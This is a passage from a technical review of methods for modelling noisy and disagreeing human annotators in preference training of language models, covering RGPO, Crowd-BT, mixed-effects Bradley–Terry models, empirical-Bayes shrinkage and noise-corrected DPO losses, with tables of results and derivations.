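| MultiPref, Llama | DPO | 39.5% → 40.7% | 35.6% → 38.3% | 43.7% → 46.6% |
| | SimPO | 52.6% → 53.3% | 60.5% → 63.3% | 36.1% → 37.6% |
| | IPO | 43.1% → 43.8% | 42.0% → 42.9% | 51.9% → 53.1% |
| MultiPref, Qwen | DPO | 49.7% → 51.2% | 50.8% → 52.0% | 78.2% → 77.1% |
| | SimPO | 69.1% → 85.4% | 73.1% → 80.1% | 82.8% → 85.2% |
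| | IPO | 57.9% → 59.1% | 54.6% → 55.8% | 81.3% → 80.9% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | DPO | 29.0% → 29.4% | 28.8% → 31.8% | 35.0% → 36.7% |
| | SimPO | 12.3% → 25.6% | 28.6% → 40.3% | 6.1% → 26.1% |
| | IPO | 31.3% → 32.6% | 38.7% → 38.8% | 40.0% → 41.8% |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen | DPO | 40.3% → 39.8% | 44.3% → 46.4% | 74.8% → 76.9% |
| | SimPO | 23.3% → 31.4% | 31.0% → 38.5% | 56.7% → 64.9% |
| | IPO | 40.6% → 40.0% | 47.6% → 48.2% | 76.4% → 78.5% |

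RGPO raised 32 of the 36 win rates. The other four, all for Qwen, fell by no more than 1.1 points. Huang and colleagues mark 15 of the gains as statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO. The average gain was 8.3 points with SimPO, 1.4 with DPO and 0.9 with IPO.

Some of the largest gains come from cases where training had made the model much worse. Before any preference training, Llama won 31.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons (raw) and 36.9% on Arena-Hard. SimPO on HelpSteer2 cut these to 12.3% and 6.1%. RGPO recovered much of the loss, but not training on the data at all would have been better on these two measures.

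### Where the gains might come from

Huang and colleagues removed each part of RGPO in turn, using Llama, DPO and MultiPref:

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Entropy weights only | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Dawid–Skene labels only | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The Dawid–Skene labels account for half or more of the gain on each measure. The evidence that the weights help is weak. At λ = 1 they range only from 0.50 for an evenly split pair to 0.88 for a unanimous one, so an evenly split pair still has more than half the weight of a unanimous one. Using 1 − H as the weight, which would give contested pairs almost no weight, scored 39.1% and 35.5% on AlpacaEval, worse than using no weights. Setting λ to 0.5 or 2.5 also scored lower than using no weights on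 all three measures. The best AlpacaEval scores came at λ = 3, where the weights range only from 0.50 to 0.66.

Each model was trained only once, so the significance marks probably do not account for random variation between training runs. The length-controlled win rate varied by 3.0 points across the six values of λ tested, with no clear trend, while the gain over ordinary DPO was 2.7 points.

The Dawid–Skene labels also both reverse some preferences and remove many pairs. On MultiPref, ordinary voting leaves 9,177 pairs after ties are dropped, and RGPO leaves 7,424, or 19% fewer. Huang and colleagues report that RGPO shortens each pass through the data and credit the cleaner training signal, but the time saved with DPO is also 19%, as expected from the smaller dataset alone. Dropping the most contested pairs might improve training even without an estimate of each annotator's reliability.

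RGPO was also compared with a simpler filter that removed annotations the annotators had marked as unsure or guessed. The filter raised the Arena-Hard win rate to 45.2%, about the same as the Dawid–Skene labels without weights, but helped less on AlpacaEval. It removed only 1,712 of 41,844 annotations (4%), so the result is weak evidence about the effect of discarding a fifth of the pairs. A fairer control would drop the 1,753 pairs with the closest votes and keep the majority label on the rest.

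HelpSteer2's public data does not identify annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone who gave the first label on a pair as one annotator, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. About 1,000 people worked on the dataset, so each of these "annotators" combines many people. Its confusion matrix can describe the average member but cannot distinguish careful people from careless ones.

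Reliability scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699 across positions, and Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the positions carry useful information. The scores could also differ because the positions contain different kinds of pairs. If the collectors asked for extra opinions mainly when the first few disagreed, the later positions would hold harder pairs, which would lower their scores even if the annotators were equally reliable. Shuffling the labels among positions and running RGPO again would show whether the positions matter.

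The equations do not support the paper's claim that its reliability scores account for difficulty because EM estimates them jointly with the latent labels. On a pair with an even posterior, either answer counts as half right and half wrong, while agreeing with everyone else on an obvious pair counts as almost entirely right. If two annotators are equally skilled, the one with more hard pairs will therefore get the lower score. The tie category may reduce this effect. EM can assign pairs with scattered votes to that category whether or not annotators called them ties, and the jump in inferred ties suggests that it did. But an annotator who picks a side on such a pair still gets a lower reliability score for not choosing "tie".

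### Posterior labels in reward training

RGPO uses the posterior to choose a label and then discards it. A developer could train on the posterior itself. If γ is the posterior probability that the first response is better and Δ̂ is the estimated reward gap, the loss for the pair becomes

−γ log σ(Δ̂) − (1 − γ) log σ(−Δ̂),

which is smallest when σ(Δ̂) = γ. For the 2–1 vote with a posterior of 0.49, the best-fitting gap is −0.04, almost a tie. The majority label would treat B as the certain winner, and the loss would keep falling however far the model pushed the gap in B's favour.

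Converting a posterior probability to a hard label discards the uncertainty. If 100 similar pairs each have a posterior of 0.6 for the first response, choosing the more probable label marks the first response as the winner in all 100, and a reward model will learn that it always wins. Drawing each label at random, with probability 0.6 for the first response, produces more wrong labels, about 48 instead of 40, but the reward model can recover the correct 60% win rate.

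Han and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that fitted a logistic regression with 32 predictors to 1,024 items. Training on the most probable labels gave the largest errors in the coefficients, random labels gave smaller errors, and the probabilities themselves gave the smallest. But the simulation used the true probabilities. Dawid–Skene posteriors are often overconfident, like the 84% that should have been 53%, and training on them would make the rewards overconfident too.

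Even a correct posterior gives only the probability that one response is better, not the size of the reward gap. That probability approaches certainty as votes accumulate, however small the advantage. Suppose ten annotators, each with an accuracy of 0.7, split 7–3. The posterior for the majority's choice is 97%, which implies a reward gap of 3.4 when used as a training target. The Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same votes gives a gap of 0.85. With 100 annotators split 70–30, the Bradley–Terry estimate would still be 0.85, but the posterior would imply a gap of 34. To keep the size of the reward meaningful, a developer has to model the individual votes and include the annotators' errors in the reward model.

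## How are differences between annotators modelled as random effects?

To account for annotators' errors in a reward model, a developer has to estimate them, often from a few dozen labels per person. Complete pooling gives everyone the same parameter, such as a single flip rate. It uses all the labels but treats a careful expert the same as someone who clicks at random. Fixed effects give each annotator a separate parameter that depends only on that person's labels, so someone with five labels can appear perfect or very unreliable by chance. Partial pooling, which lies between the two, treats the parameters as random effects, meaning draws from a population distribution whose mean and spread the developer also estimates. An annotator's estimate is then close to the population mean if they have few labels and close to the estimate from their own labels alone if they have many.

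### Which differences affect a comparison

Suppose annotators rate responses from 0 to 100, and annotator j gives response y a rating of β_j + α_j r(y), plus some noise. The offset β_j measures how generous the person is, and the slope α_j is the number of points they give for one unit of reward. If the same person rates two responses, the difference between the ratings is

(β_j + α_j r(y₁)) − (β_j + α_j r(y₂)) = α_jΔ.

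An annotator's offset cancels when the same person rates both responses. One annotator might rate the responses 80 and 70 and a stricter one 50 and 40, but both prefer the first by 10 points. A developer who trains on preference labels can therefore ignore how generous each annotator is, unless the pairs combine different people's ratings. If the generous annotator rates only the worse response and the strict one only the better response, the worse one appears to win by 70 to 50.

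Other differences between annotators do not cancel:

| Annotator term | Probability of preferring the first response |
|---|---|
| Offset β_j | σ(Δ) |
| Slope, or sharpness, s_j | σ(s_jΔ) |
| Position bias b_j | σ(Δ + b_j) |
| Reliability η_j | η_jσ(Δ) + (1 − η_j)σ(−Δ) |

Position bias remains because it favours a place on the screen, and only one of the two responses can be there.

### Crowd-BT: a reliability for each annotator

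The last row of the table is the Crowd-BT model, which *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) introduced for ranking documents and images. It is the flip model with a separate flip rate of 1 − η_j for each annotator j. An annotator with η_j = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model. At η_j = 0.5, the annotator is equally likely to choose either item whatever the reward gap, so their labels have no effect on the estimated rewards. At η_j = 0, the annotator reverses every judgement, and the model corrects for this by reversing their labels.

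*Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) describes Crowd-BT as a combination of Dawid–Skene and Bradley–Terry, and notes that even a fully reliable annotator sometimes prefers the worse item. Crowd-BT assumes that each annotator makes a new Bradley–Terry judgement and may then reverse it, rather than trying to find a shared latent label. It therefore preserves the size of the reward gap, which a Dawid–Skene posterior does not.

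Crowd-BT also gets more information from the same labels. For close pairs, the information in a label is proportional to (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. Suppose half the annotators never flip and half flip 40% of labels. An analyst who knows only the average rate of 20% gets 0.36 units of information per label. An analyst who knows each annotator's rate gets an average of (1 + 0.04)/2 = 0.52, which is equivalent to having 44% more labels.

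To fit the model, Chen and colleagues hold the reliabilities fixed and find the scores that make the labels most probable, then hold the scores fixed and update the reliabilities, and repeat. To keep the scores finite, they add an imaginary item that has won once and lost once against every real item. The algorithm starts with η_j = 1 for every annotator. This matters because the likelihood of the real labels has a mirror-image solution with all the scores reversed, as in Dawid–Skene.

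A simulation with 100 items and 100 annotators shows the effect of the starting point. Ten annotators labelled each of 400 pairs. The table gives the share of item pairs that each method ranked correctly. One of the methods is a version of Crowd-BT that used five questions with known answers to set the starting reliabilities.

| Average reliability | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, starting from 1 | Crowd-BT, starting from known answers |
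|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |

When most annotators were usually wrong, Crowd-BT without known answers found the reversed ranking. The result at 0.50 was probably partly luck. Half the annotators were better than chance and half were worse, so another random sample could have produced the opposite ranking.

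In another simulation, Chen and colleagues used one label for each of 4,000 pairs. Crowd-BT ranked 95.5% of item pairs correctly, compared with 84.9% for Bradley–Terry. One label per pair was enough because each item appeared in about 80 comparisons, which made its score easy to estimate. Preference data lacks this advantage when each response appears in only one pair.

The gain was smaller on real data. Chen and colleagues had 624 online workers make 12,728 judgements about which of two passages was harder to read, using 491 documents with known reading levels. With the same penalty on the scores, Crowd-BT ranked 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.6% for a model that gave each annotator a different amount of noise, 68.2% for Bradley–Terry and 66.9% for Bradley–Terry after a majority vote on each pair. About half the workers had a Crowd-BT reliability estimate of 1, the maximum,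 but they had made only about 20 judgements each, so many could have reached it by luck. Partial pooling would have pulled these estimates towards the group average.

For a version that chooses which pair to label next, the paper does put a prior on reliability, such as a Beta distribution with a mean of 0.91. The prior protects against extreme estimates in the same way, but the analyst sets its strength instead of learning it from the differences between annotators.

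Later papers do not all define "reliability" the same way. *E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) scores emotions in videos using a model in which an unreliable annotator guesses at random among win, loss and tie. Without ties, a reliability of 0.8 would mean a flip rate of 10% in this model but 20% in Crowd-BT. The *E3mo-Bench* model also cannot represent someone who answers backwards.

Crowd-BT handles position bias badly because it treats an annotator who reacts to position as one who answers at random, as Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*. Their alternative, factorBT, assumes that an annotator sometimes gives a Bradley–Terry judgement and otherwise responds to an irrelevant feature such as position, and it estimates both tendencies for each person. An annotator who judges properly 60% of the time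 and otherwise clicks the first response will choose the second only after judging properly, so votes for the second response deserve full weight. If the two rewards are known to differ by 2, but not which is higher, a vote for the second response multiplies the odds that it is better by 7.4, while a vote for the first multiplies its odds by only 2.0. Crowd-BT would estimate this annotator's reliability at about 0.8 and use a factor of 2.7 for both votes.

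### Drawing annotators from a population

A mixed-effects Bradley–Terry model combines rewards that are the same for everyone with annotator terms that vary at random:

P = σ(s_jΔ), with s_j drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance τ²

Fixing the mean of the annotators' slopes at 1 sets the scale of the rewards. A second random effect can represent position bias. Chen and colleagues object that models with a different noise level for each person cannot distinguish guessing from answering backwards, but a model with a slope for each person can if it allows negative slopes. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares methods of this kind with Crowd-BT and notes that an annotator with a slope near zero contributes almost random comparisons, which the model gives little weight.

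The sharpness of any one annotator is unknown, so the likelihood averages over all the values it could have:

L = Π_j ∫ Π_i P(y_ij | s, Δ_i) f(s) ds

Here y_ij is annotator j's label on pair i, and f is the population distribution. The integral has no simple formula, so analysts approximate it numerically or draw samples from the posterior distribution of all the parameters. For a large reward model, an option that takes less computation is to train each s_j along with the network and add a penalty of (s_j − 1)²/(2τ²) to the loss. The developer then has to estimate τ² separately, because choosing it to maximise the joint probability of the labels and the s_j would drive it to zero and every s_j to exactly 1.

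Researchers already use hierarchical models for smaller problems. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a dataset of mental-healthcare questions annotated by clinicians, adds annotator parameters to a Bradley–Terry model to reduce overfitting on individual questions. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also accounts for differences in rater quality when combining comparisons into a ranking.

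In a mixed-effects model, the preference probability of an annotator with average sharpness differs from the average of all annotators' probabilities. This average is the share of labels a developer would observe. Suppose half the annotators have a sharpness of 0.5 and half 1.5, or that half have a position bias of −1 and half +1. The brackets show the gap that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model would fit to the pooled labels.

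| True gap | Average annotator | All annotators, sharpness varies | All annotators, position bias varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 62% (0.49) | 60% (0.40) |
| 1 | 73% | 72% (0.94) | 69% (0.80) |
| 2 | 88% | 84% (1.67) | 84% (1.67) |
| 4 | 98% | 94% (2.74) | 97% (3.58) |

Pooling compresses the gaps even though no annotator flips a label. At a gap of 4, the sharper annotators prefer the better response 99.8% of the time, only slightly more often than the average annotator, while the less sharp ones prefer it 88% of the time. In Crowd-BT, averaging the label probability over annotators always gives the same result as computing it at the average η_j, because the probability is linear in η_j.

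Developers need the average over annotators to predict the share of people who will prefer a response, and the mixed-effects estimate to measure the reward gap as a typical annotator perceives it. Liu and colleagues argue in their survey that deciding what to estimate is the central statistical difficulty here, more so than fitting a richer model.

### How far to shrink an estimate

Suppose an annotator's own labels give an estimate x of their true slope θ, with sampling variance V. Across the population, slopes have mean μ and variance τ². Shrinkage combines the two sources:

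estimate = ωx + (1 − ω)μ

The error has two parts: ω times the sampling error in x, and 1 − ω times the distance between this annotator and the mean. If the two are independent, the expected squared error is

ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ².

Setting the derivative with respect to ω to zero gives ωV = (1 − ω)τ², and so

ω = τ²/(τ² + V).

For example, an annotator's labels might give an estimated slope of 1.6 in a population with a mean of 1.0. If the variance between annotators is τ² = 0.04 and the sampling variance of this annotator's estimate is V = 0.12, the weight on that estimate is 0.04/0.16 = 0.25, and the shrunken estimate is 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 1.15. Three quarters of the annotator's apparent difference from the mean is probably noise. The expected squared error is 0.03, compared with 0.04 for using the population mean and 0.12 for using the annotator's own estimate. With four times as many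 labels, V would fall to 0.03 and the shrunken estimate would rise to 1.34.

The analyst can estimate τ² by subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the separate estimates. If the separate slopes have a variance of 0.16 and their average V is 0.12, real differences account for the remaining 0.04. If the result is negative, the analyst sets τ² to zero and gives everyone the population mean. Because the population values are estimated from the same data, this approach is called empirical Bayes.

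### PEBS: shrinkage on annotators' ratings

In *PEBS* (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), Raj (2026) applied this method to PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and rated the responses from 0 to 100. Raj first trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on everyone's preferences, then kept it fixed while fitting a regression for each of 1,394 annotators with at least six ratings. Each regression predicted the annotator's ratings from the model's rewards using an offset and a slope, and PEBS shrank both towards the population mean. The table gives the root mean squared error, in points, on ratings left out of the regressions.

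| Method | Error | Change from shared conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model without conversion | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One conversion shared by all annotators | 25.52 | – |
| Separate conversion for each annotator | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Separate conversions with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.6% |

Most of the 2.19-point improvement came from allowing annotators to differ at all. Shrinkage contributed only 0.40 points, although it beat the separate fits for 77% of annotators. It matters most for people with few ratings. Raj's variance estimates imply that shrinkage keeps about 56% of an annotator's deviation from the average offset when they have six ratings, and about 86% when they have 30. With about three ratings per annotator, shrinkage did worse than the shared conversion. It did better once an annotator had five, whereas separate fits needed 20 to match the shared conversion.

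In stricter tests, the improvement fell to 7.6% when Raj predicted each person's later ratings from earlier ones, and to 5.9% when Raj left out whole conversations. In the latter test, P-GenRM, a rival method that groups similar users, achieved 8.1%. PEBS also made predictions worse for 28% of annotators. Raj warns that if people from underrepresented groups have fewer ratings, the method will pull their estimates most strongly towards everyone else's average.

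In an ablation of PEBS, correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 8.58% for the full method. Offset correction still helped when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the responses. Most of the benefit therefore comes from learning whether a person usually gives high or low ratings, which requires no reward model. Adding the slopes reduced the error by about one more percentage point, or roughly 0.3 points on the 100-point scale. Only the slope correction could matter for preference labels, because offsets cancel when the same person compares two responses.

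Raj repeated the test on PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful 150 prompts were, and correcting both the offsets and the slopes reduced the error by 9.66%. On this dataset, however, correcting only the offsets or only the slopes increased the error. Raj concludes that both corrections are necessary. But the paper's formula for predicting the improvement adds together a separate gain from each correction, so the result is hard to explain.

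The same formula predicted the improvement to within 0.2 percentage points on four sets of ratings. On MultiPref, whose annotators compare responses directly, it predicted 18%, but the actual improvement was 0.5%. Raj attributes the failure to MultiPref's five-point scale, which does not fit the assumption of normally distributed effects. One would also expect a small improvement when offsets cancel, though that would not explain why the prediction was so high.

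In another test, on HelpSteer2, PEBS did badly with some base models. Lacking annotator identities, Raj treated the dataset's five rating scales, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five annotators. When Raj trained the reward models to predict coherence, PEBS reduced the error on coherence by 42% for Phi-3-medium-14B but increased it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. The result for Mistral-Small-22B was inconclusive. When Raj trained the models to predict verbosity instead, PEBS reduced the error on coherence by 42% to 43% for all four. The Llama and Yi models trained on coherence gave nearly the same coherence score to every response, which makes slopes hard to estimate, but shrinkage should protect against this. Because the test used rating scales in place of people, it provides little evidence about differences between annotators, but it does show that the correction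 can do harm if the reward model is poor.

PEBS is a single-author workshop paper, so its results need independent replication, particularly the ones that conflict with its own theory.

### Why calibration cannot improve the ranking

Raj proves that PEBS cannot change pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward, as long as each annotator's slope α_j is positive. In that case, if r(y₁) > r(y₂), then α_j r(y₁) + β_j > α_j r(y₂) + β_j. The corrected reward therefore ranks every list of responses in the same order as the original reward, and the highest-scoring response stays the same. On PRISM, one annotator had a slightly negative slope, which breaks the assumption, but measured accuracy was still 68.34% both with and without shrinkage.

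The correction can change losses that depend on the size of the gap. The Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs improved by 5.7% on average, but the median change was close to zero. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of annotators with unusual offsets. An offset cancels when one person judges both responses, so the slopes must have produced the change.

In the last stage of training, the offset cancels again and the slope only rescales the rewards, so training on one annotator's corrected reward is equivalent to training on the original reward with the penalty weight divided by α_j. Averaging the corrected rewards over annotators also leaves a single slope and offset. In a reinforcement-learning test on PRISM, Raj found that training collapsed with the uncorrected reward once the model had moved far enough from its starting point, but not with the corrected reward, though a stronger penalty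 might have prevented the collapse just as well.

Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs, then trained new models on the relabelled pairs with DPO. Accuracy on pairs from new users rose by 12.9 percentage points for Mistral-7B, averaged over seven runs, and by 8.8 points in a single run with Llama-3-8B. The proof doesn't cover relabelling, because relabelling changes the training data. But the uncorrected reward would rank the responses in each pair the same way, so it should produce the same labels. The improvement may therefore come from replacing noisy human labels with a reward model's predictions rather than from the annotator corrections.

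Annotator slopes can change which response ranks higher if the developer estimates them while training the reward model. When the estimated reward gap between two responses is near zero, each label pushes it by an amount proportional to the annotator's slope. If one annotator with a slope of 1.5 prefers response A and two with slopes of 0.4 prefer B, the push toward A is 1.5 and the combined push toward B is 0.8, so A gets the higher reward even though most of the annotators preferred B. Whether A should rank higher depends on why the other two annotators have low estimated slopes, since a low slope can reflect different values as well as carelessness.

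## How can the training loss be corrected when the flip rate is known?

A developer who knows the flip rate, for example from golden questions or a model such as Crowd-BT, can use it to correct the training loss. Researchers have tried three methods with DPO: the forward correction, the unbiased correction and label smoothing. With enough data, the forward and unbiased corrections recover the true reward gaps. Label smoothing doesn't recover them, and it changes the loss in the opposite direction from the unbiased correction.

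All three start from the logistic loss that reward models and DPO already use:

ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) = −log σ(m)

Here m is the margin in favour of the response labelled better. A flip swaps the two responses, which turns m into −m. The losses before and after a flip differ by exactly the margin:

ℓ(−m) = log(1 + e^m) = log(e^m(1 + e^(−m))) = ℓ(m) + m

### Deriving the three losses

The forward correction adds flips to the model's predicted probability before taking the negative logarithm:

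L_forward(m) = −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)]

This is maximum likelihood for the flip model, or Crowd-BT with one flip rate for all annotators. Training settles where the model's gap equals the true gap Δ, because the predictions then match the observed share of labels.

The unbiased correction instead looks for a loss L whose average over flips equals the loss on the clean label. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived it for classifiers in general. It has to satisfy two equations, one for each clean label:

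(1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m) = ℓ(m)

(1 − ε)L(−m) + εL(m) = ℓ(−m)

Multiplying the upper equation by 1 − ε and the lower one by ε, then subtracting, leaves

L_unbiased(m) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)]/(1 − 2ε) = ℓ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) applied this loss to preference labels in *Provably Robust DPO* and called the result robust DPO. The original loss also allows a different flip rate for each clean label, so a developer could use an annotator's whole confusion matrix.

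Label smoothing treats each label as partly right and partly wrong:

L_smooth(m) = (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + εm

Eric Mitchell proposed this version of DPO in a 2023 note, under the name conservative DPO.

Smoothing therefore penalises the margin, while the unbiased correction rewards it. Suppose the flip rate is 0.2 and the model assigns a gap of 2 in favour of the response that the clean label prefers:

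| Loss | Label not flipped | Label flipped | Average over flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on flipped data | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.527 |
| Forward | 0.32 | 1.30 | 0.51 |
| Unbiased | −0.54 | 2.79 | 0.127 |
| Label smoothing | 0.53 | 1.73 | 0.77 |

Only the unbiased correction averages to 0.127, the loss on the clean label. Chowdhury and colleagues consider it a drawback that the other two losses do not. This objection seems weak for the forward correction, because training depends on where the loss is lowest, and the forward correction has its minimum in the right place.

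### Why the signs are opposite

The ordinary loss, averaged over flips, is (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + εm, which equals the label-smoothed loss on clean data. The unbiased correction removes the extra term εm, whereas applying label smoothing to the flipped labels smooths them a second time.

If a share P of the labels favours the first response, label smoothing gives an estimated gap m that satisfies σ(m) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024) prove a more general form of this result in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*. But the annotators' flips have already changed P by the same formula, so smoothing shrinks the gap a second time. At a flip rate of 0.2, ordinary training shrinks a true gap of 2 to 0.99, and smoothing with ε = 0.2 shrinks it further to 0.56. Label smoothing is therefore not a noise-corrected loss, which by definition aims at the same answer as training on clean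 labels.

The case for smoothing rests on a different assumption about the clean labels from the one behind the unbiased correction. The unbiased correction averages over the records that a given clean label could have produced. It assumes that ordinary training on clean labels would be fine, because Bradley–Terry choice noise in those labels keeps the margins finite. Smoothing instead averages over the clean labels that could lie behind a given record. If every pair has a definite right answer and each record is right with probability 1 − ε, a model given one label for a pair should assign that label probability 1 − ε. The smoothed loss is lowest at that probability, which corresponds to a margin of 1.39 when ε = 0.2, whereas the ordinary loss would push the margin up without limit.

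This argument is flawed because it assigns every record the same chance of being wrong. Under the flip model with a true gap of 2, a label for the better response has a 3% chance of being a flip, while a label for the worse response has a 65% chance. A model that has learned from similar pairs can distinguish these cases. The forward correction makes this distinction, since its gradient equals that of label smoothing with ε replaced, for each label, by the flip probability implied by the model's current rewards.

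Smoothing can still help by reducing variance. Huang, Sharma and Mao analyse it without any flips, treating choice noise as the problem. Without smoothing, the gradient from one label is right on average but noisy. With a smoothing parameter of 0.5, both labels give the same gradient, which removes both the noise and the information. They show that expected squared error is smallest when the parameter is 2q(1 − q), where q is the true preference probability. This is 0.21 for a pair with a gap of 2 and 0.5 for a tie. In simulated logistic regressions with many parameters relative to the data, a related rule, the smaller of q and 1 − q, gave lower average test loss than no smoothing. However, the simulation used the true q, which developers don't know.

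### What each loss does with a contradicted label

The difference matters most when the model is confident and the label disagrees with it. The table shows how strongly one label pushes the margin up at ε = 0.2, where a negative number means the label pushes it down.

| Margin | Ordinary | Smoothing | Unbiased | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 (label strongly contradicts the model) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 0.01 |
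| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 6 (label strongly agrees with the model) | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

Under the ordinary loss, a pair's gradient weight (the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the margin) falls from 1 to 0 along an S-shaped curve as the margin increases. Smoothing lowers the whole curve by the flip rate ε, so the weight becomes negative at large margins. The unbiased correction raises the curve by ε/(1 − 2ε), so the weight never reaches zero. The forward correction gives a hump-shaped curve that approaches zero at both ends and, for ε = 0.2, peaks at 0.33 near a margin of −0.7.

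Only the forward correction treats a label that strongly contradicts the model's prediction as a probable flip and ignores it. This protects a good model from bad labels, but if early training or a shared bias has made the model confidently wrong about a type of response, correct labels will hardly change its predictions.

The unbiased correction instead gives contradicted labels more weight than ordinary DPO does, without trying to identify which labels are flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that a flipped label therefore moves their model further in the wrong direction, and they rely on the unflipped majority to outweigh it. The updates average out to what clean labels would have given, but only if there are enough labels.

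### The price of being right on average

In the example with a margin of 2, a flip changes the ordinary loss by 2.00 and the unbiased loss by 3.33. In general, a flip at margin m changes the ordinary loss by m and the unbiased loss by m/(1 − 2ε). The unbiased correction therefore multiplies the standard deviation of the loss by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.7 at a flip rate of 20% and 5 at 40%. Smoothing multiplies the standard deviation by 1 − 2ε, which reduces variance but increases bias.

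Chowdhury and colleagues point out that omitting the division by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance bounded, even as ε approaches one half. The omission doesn't change which model minimises the loss, but it leaves the signal weaker without reducing the noise, because the division restores the signal to its original strength.

A more practical problem is that the unbiased loss has no lower bound. With a flip rate of 20%, it is already −0.54 at a margin of 2, and it keeps falling by about a third of a point for each extra point of margin. Suppose nine of ten labels on a pair favour the first response. The expected share can't exceed 80% at this flip rate, so the excess must be due to chance. The average unbiased loss on the ten labels, ℓ(m) − m/6, still falls without limit as the margin grows. The forward-corrected loss also keeps falling, but it levels off, so its gradient shrinks towards zero.

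Most pairs have only one label, so a model flexible enough to memorize them can reduce the unbiased loss without limit. Natarajan and colleagues state their lemma for bounded losses, but the logistic loss is unbounded, and Chowdhury and co-authors assume a limit on the model's outputs. In practice, a developer would have to stop training early or cap the margin. Unlike the forward loss, the unbiased loss is convex in the margin, because the correction adds only a linear term to the logistic loss.

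### Robust DPO in theory and in experiments

For a model whose log-probabilities are linear in d parameters, up to normalisation, and n comparisons that cover the features well, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated parameters is, with high probability, at most of order

1/(γβ(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n).

β is DPO's penalty weight, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the range of margins the model can produce. Reaching a given accuracy therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as with clean data. This is the same factor by which flips raise the number of votes needed on a close pair, so the correction removes the bias but does not recover the information that the flips destroyed.

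The bound is less informative for real language models. For neural networks, it contains a term that doesn't vanish however much data there is. Even in the linear case, 1/γ grows exponentially with the range of rewards, so the bound is useful for showing how the error scales but not for predicting its size.

In the main experiment, GPT-2 Large completed movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Chowdhury and co-authors kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, then flipped the labels on 40% of the 10,000 training pairs. The table gives the average reward at two points in training.

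| Method | After 400 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO on flipped labels | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Robust DPO matched training on clean labels despite the high flip rate, but the conditions suited it. The flips were uniform and their rate was known. The clean labels also had no choice noise, because the response the classifier scored higher always won. The ideal margin was therefore infinite, so a loss that keeps pushing margins upwards could do little harm.

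They also trained separate reward models on flipped labels and used reinforcement learning to tune the language model. The average reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased correction. Smoothing beat the ordinary loss here but ended below it with DPO, so its value seems to depend on the rest of the training method.

They tested the methods on real labels from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, without adding any flips. They tried four values of ε for robust DPO, found that 0.1 worked best, and used the same value for conservative DPO. The figures are the improvements, in per cent, in each method's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses, compared with the model before preference training.

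| Method | GPT-2 Large | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2 | 45.8 |
| Conservative DPO | 18.3 | 39.2 |
| Robust DPO | 24.3 | 51.2 |

The ranking agrees with the theory, but it also matches how strongly each loss pushes the margin up. If these models simply benefited from moving further from their starting point, the results would look the same even if no label were wrong. Comparing them with ordinary DPO at several values of β would help separate the two explanations. The test also slightly favors robust DPO, because ε was chosen for that method and then reused for the competing one.

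### Soft preference labels

Smoothing can use a different ε for each pair. If a developer has several votes on a pair, or an AI judge that reports probabilities, the estimated share p̂ who prefer the first response can replace 1 − ε as a soft preference label. The loss then has the same form as for a Dawid–Skene posterior and is minimized at σ(m) = p̂, which is correct if p̂ is accurate. The double shrinkage occurs only when a developer smooths labels whose average already reflects the noise.

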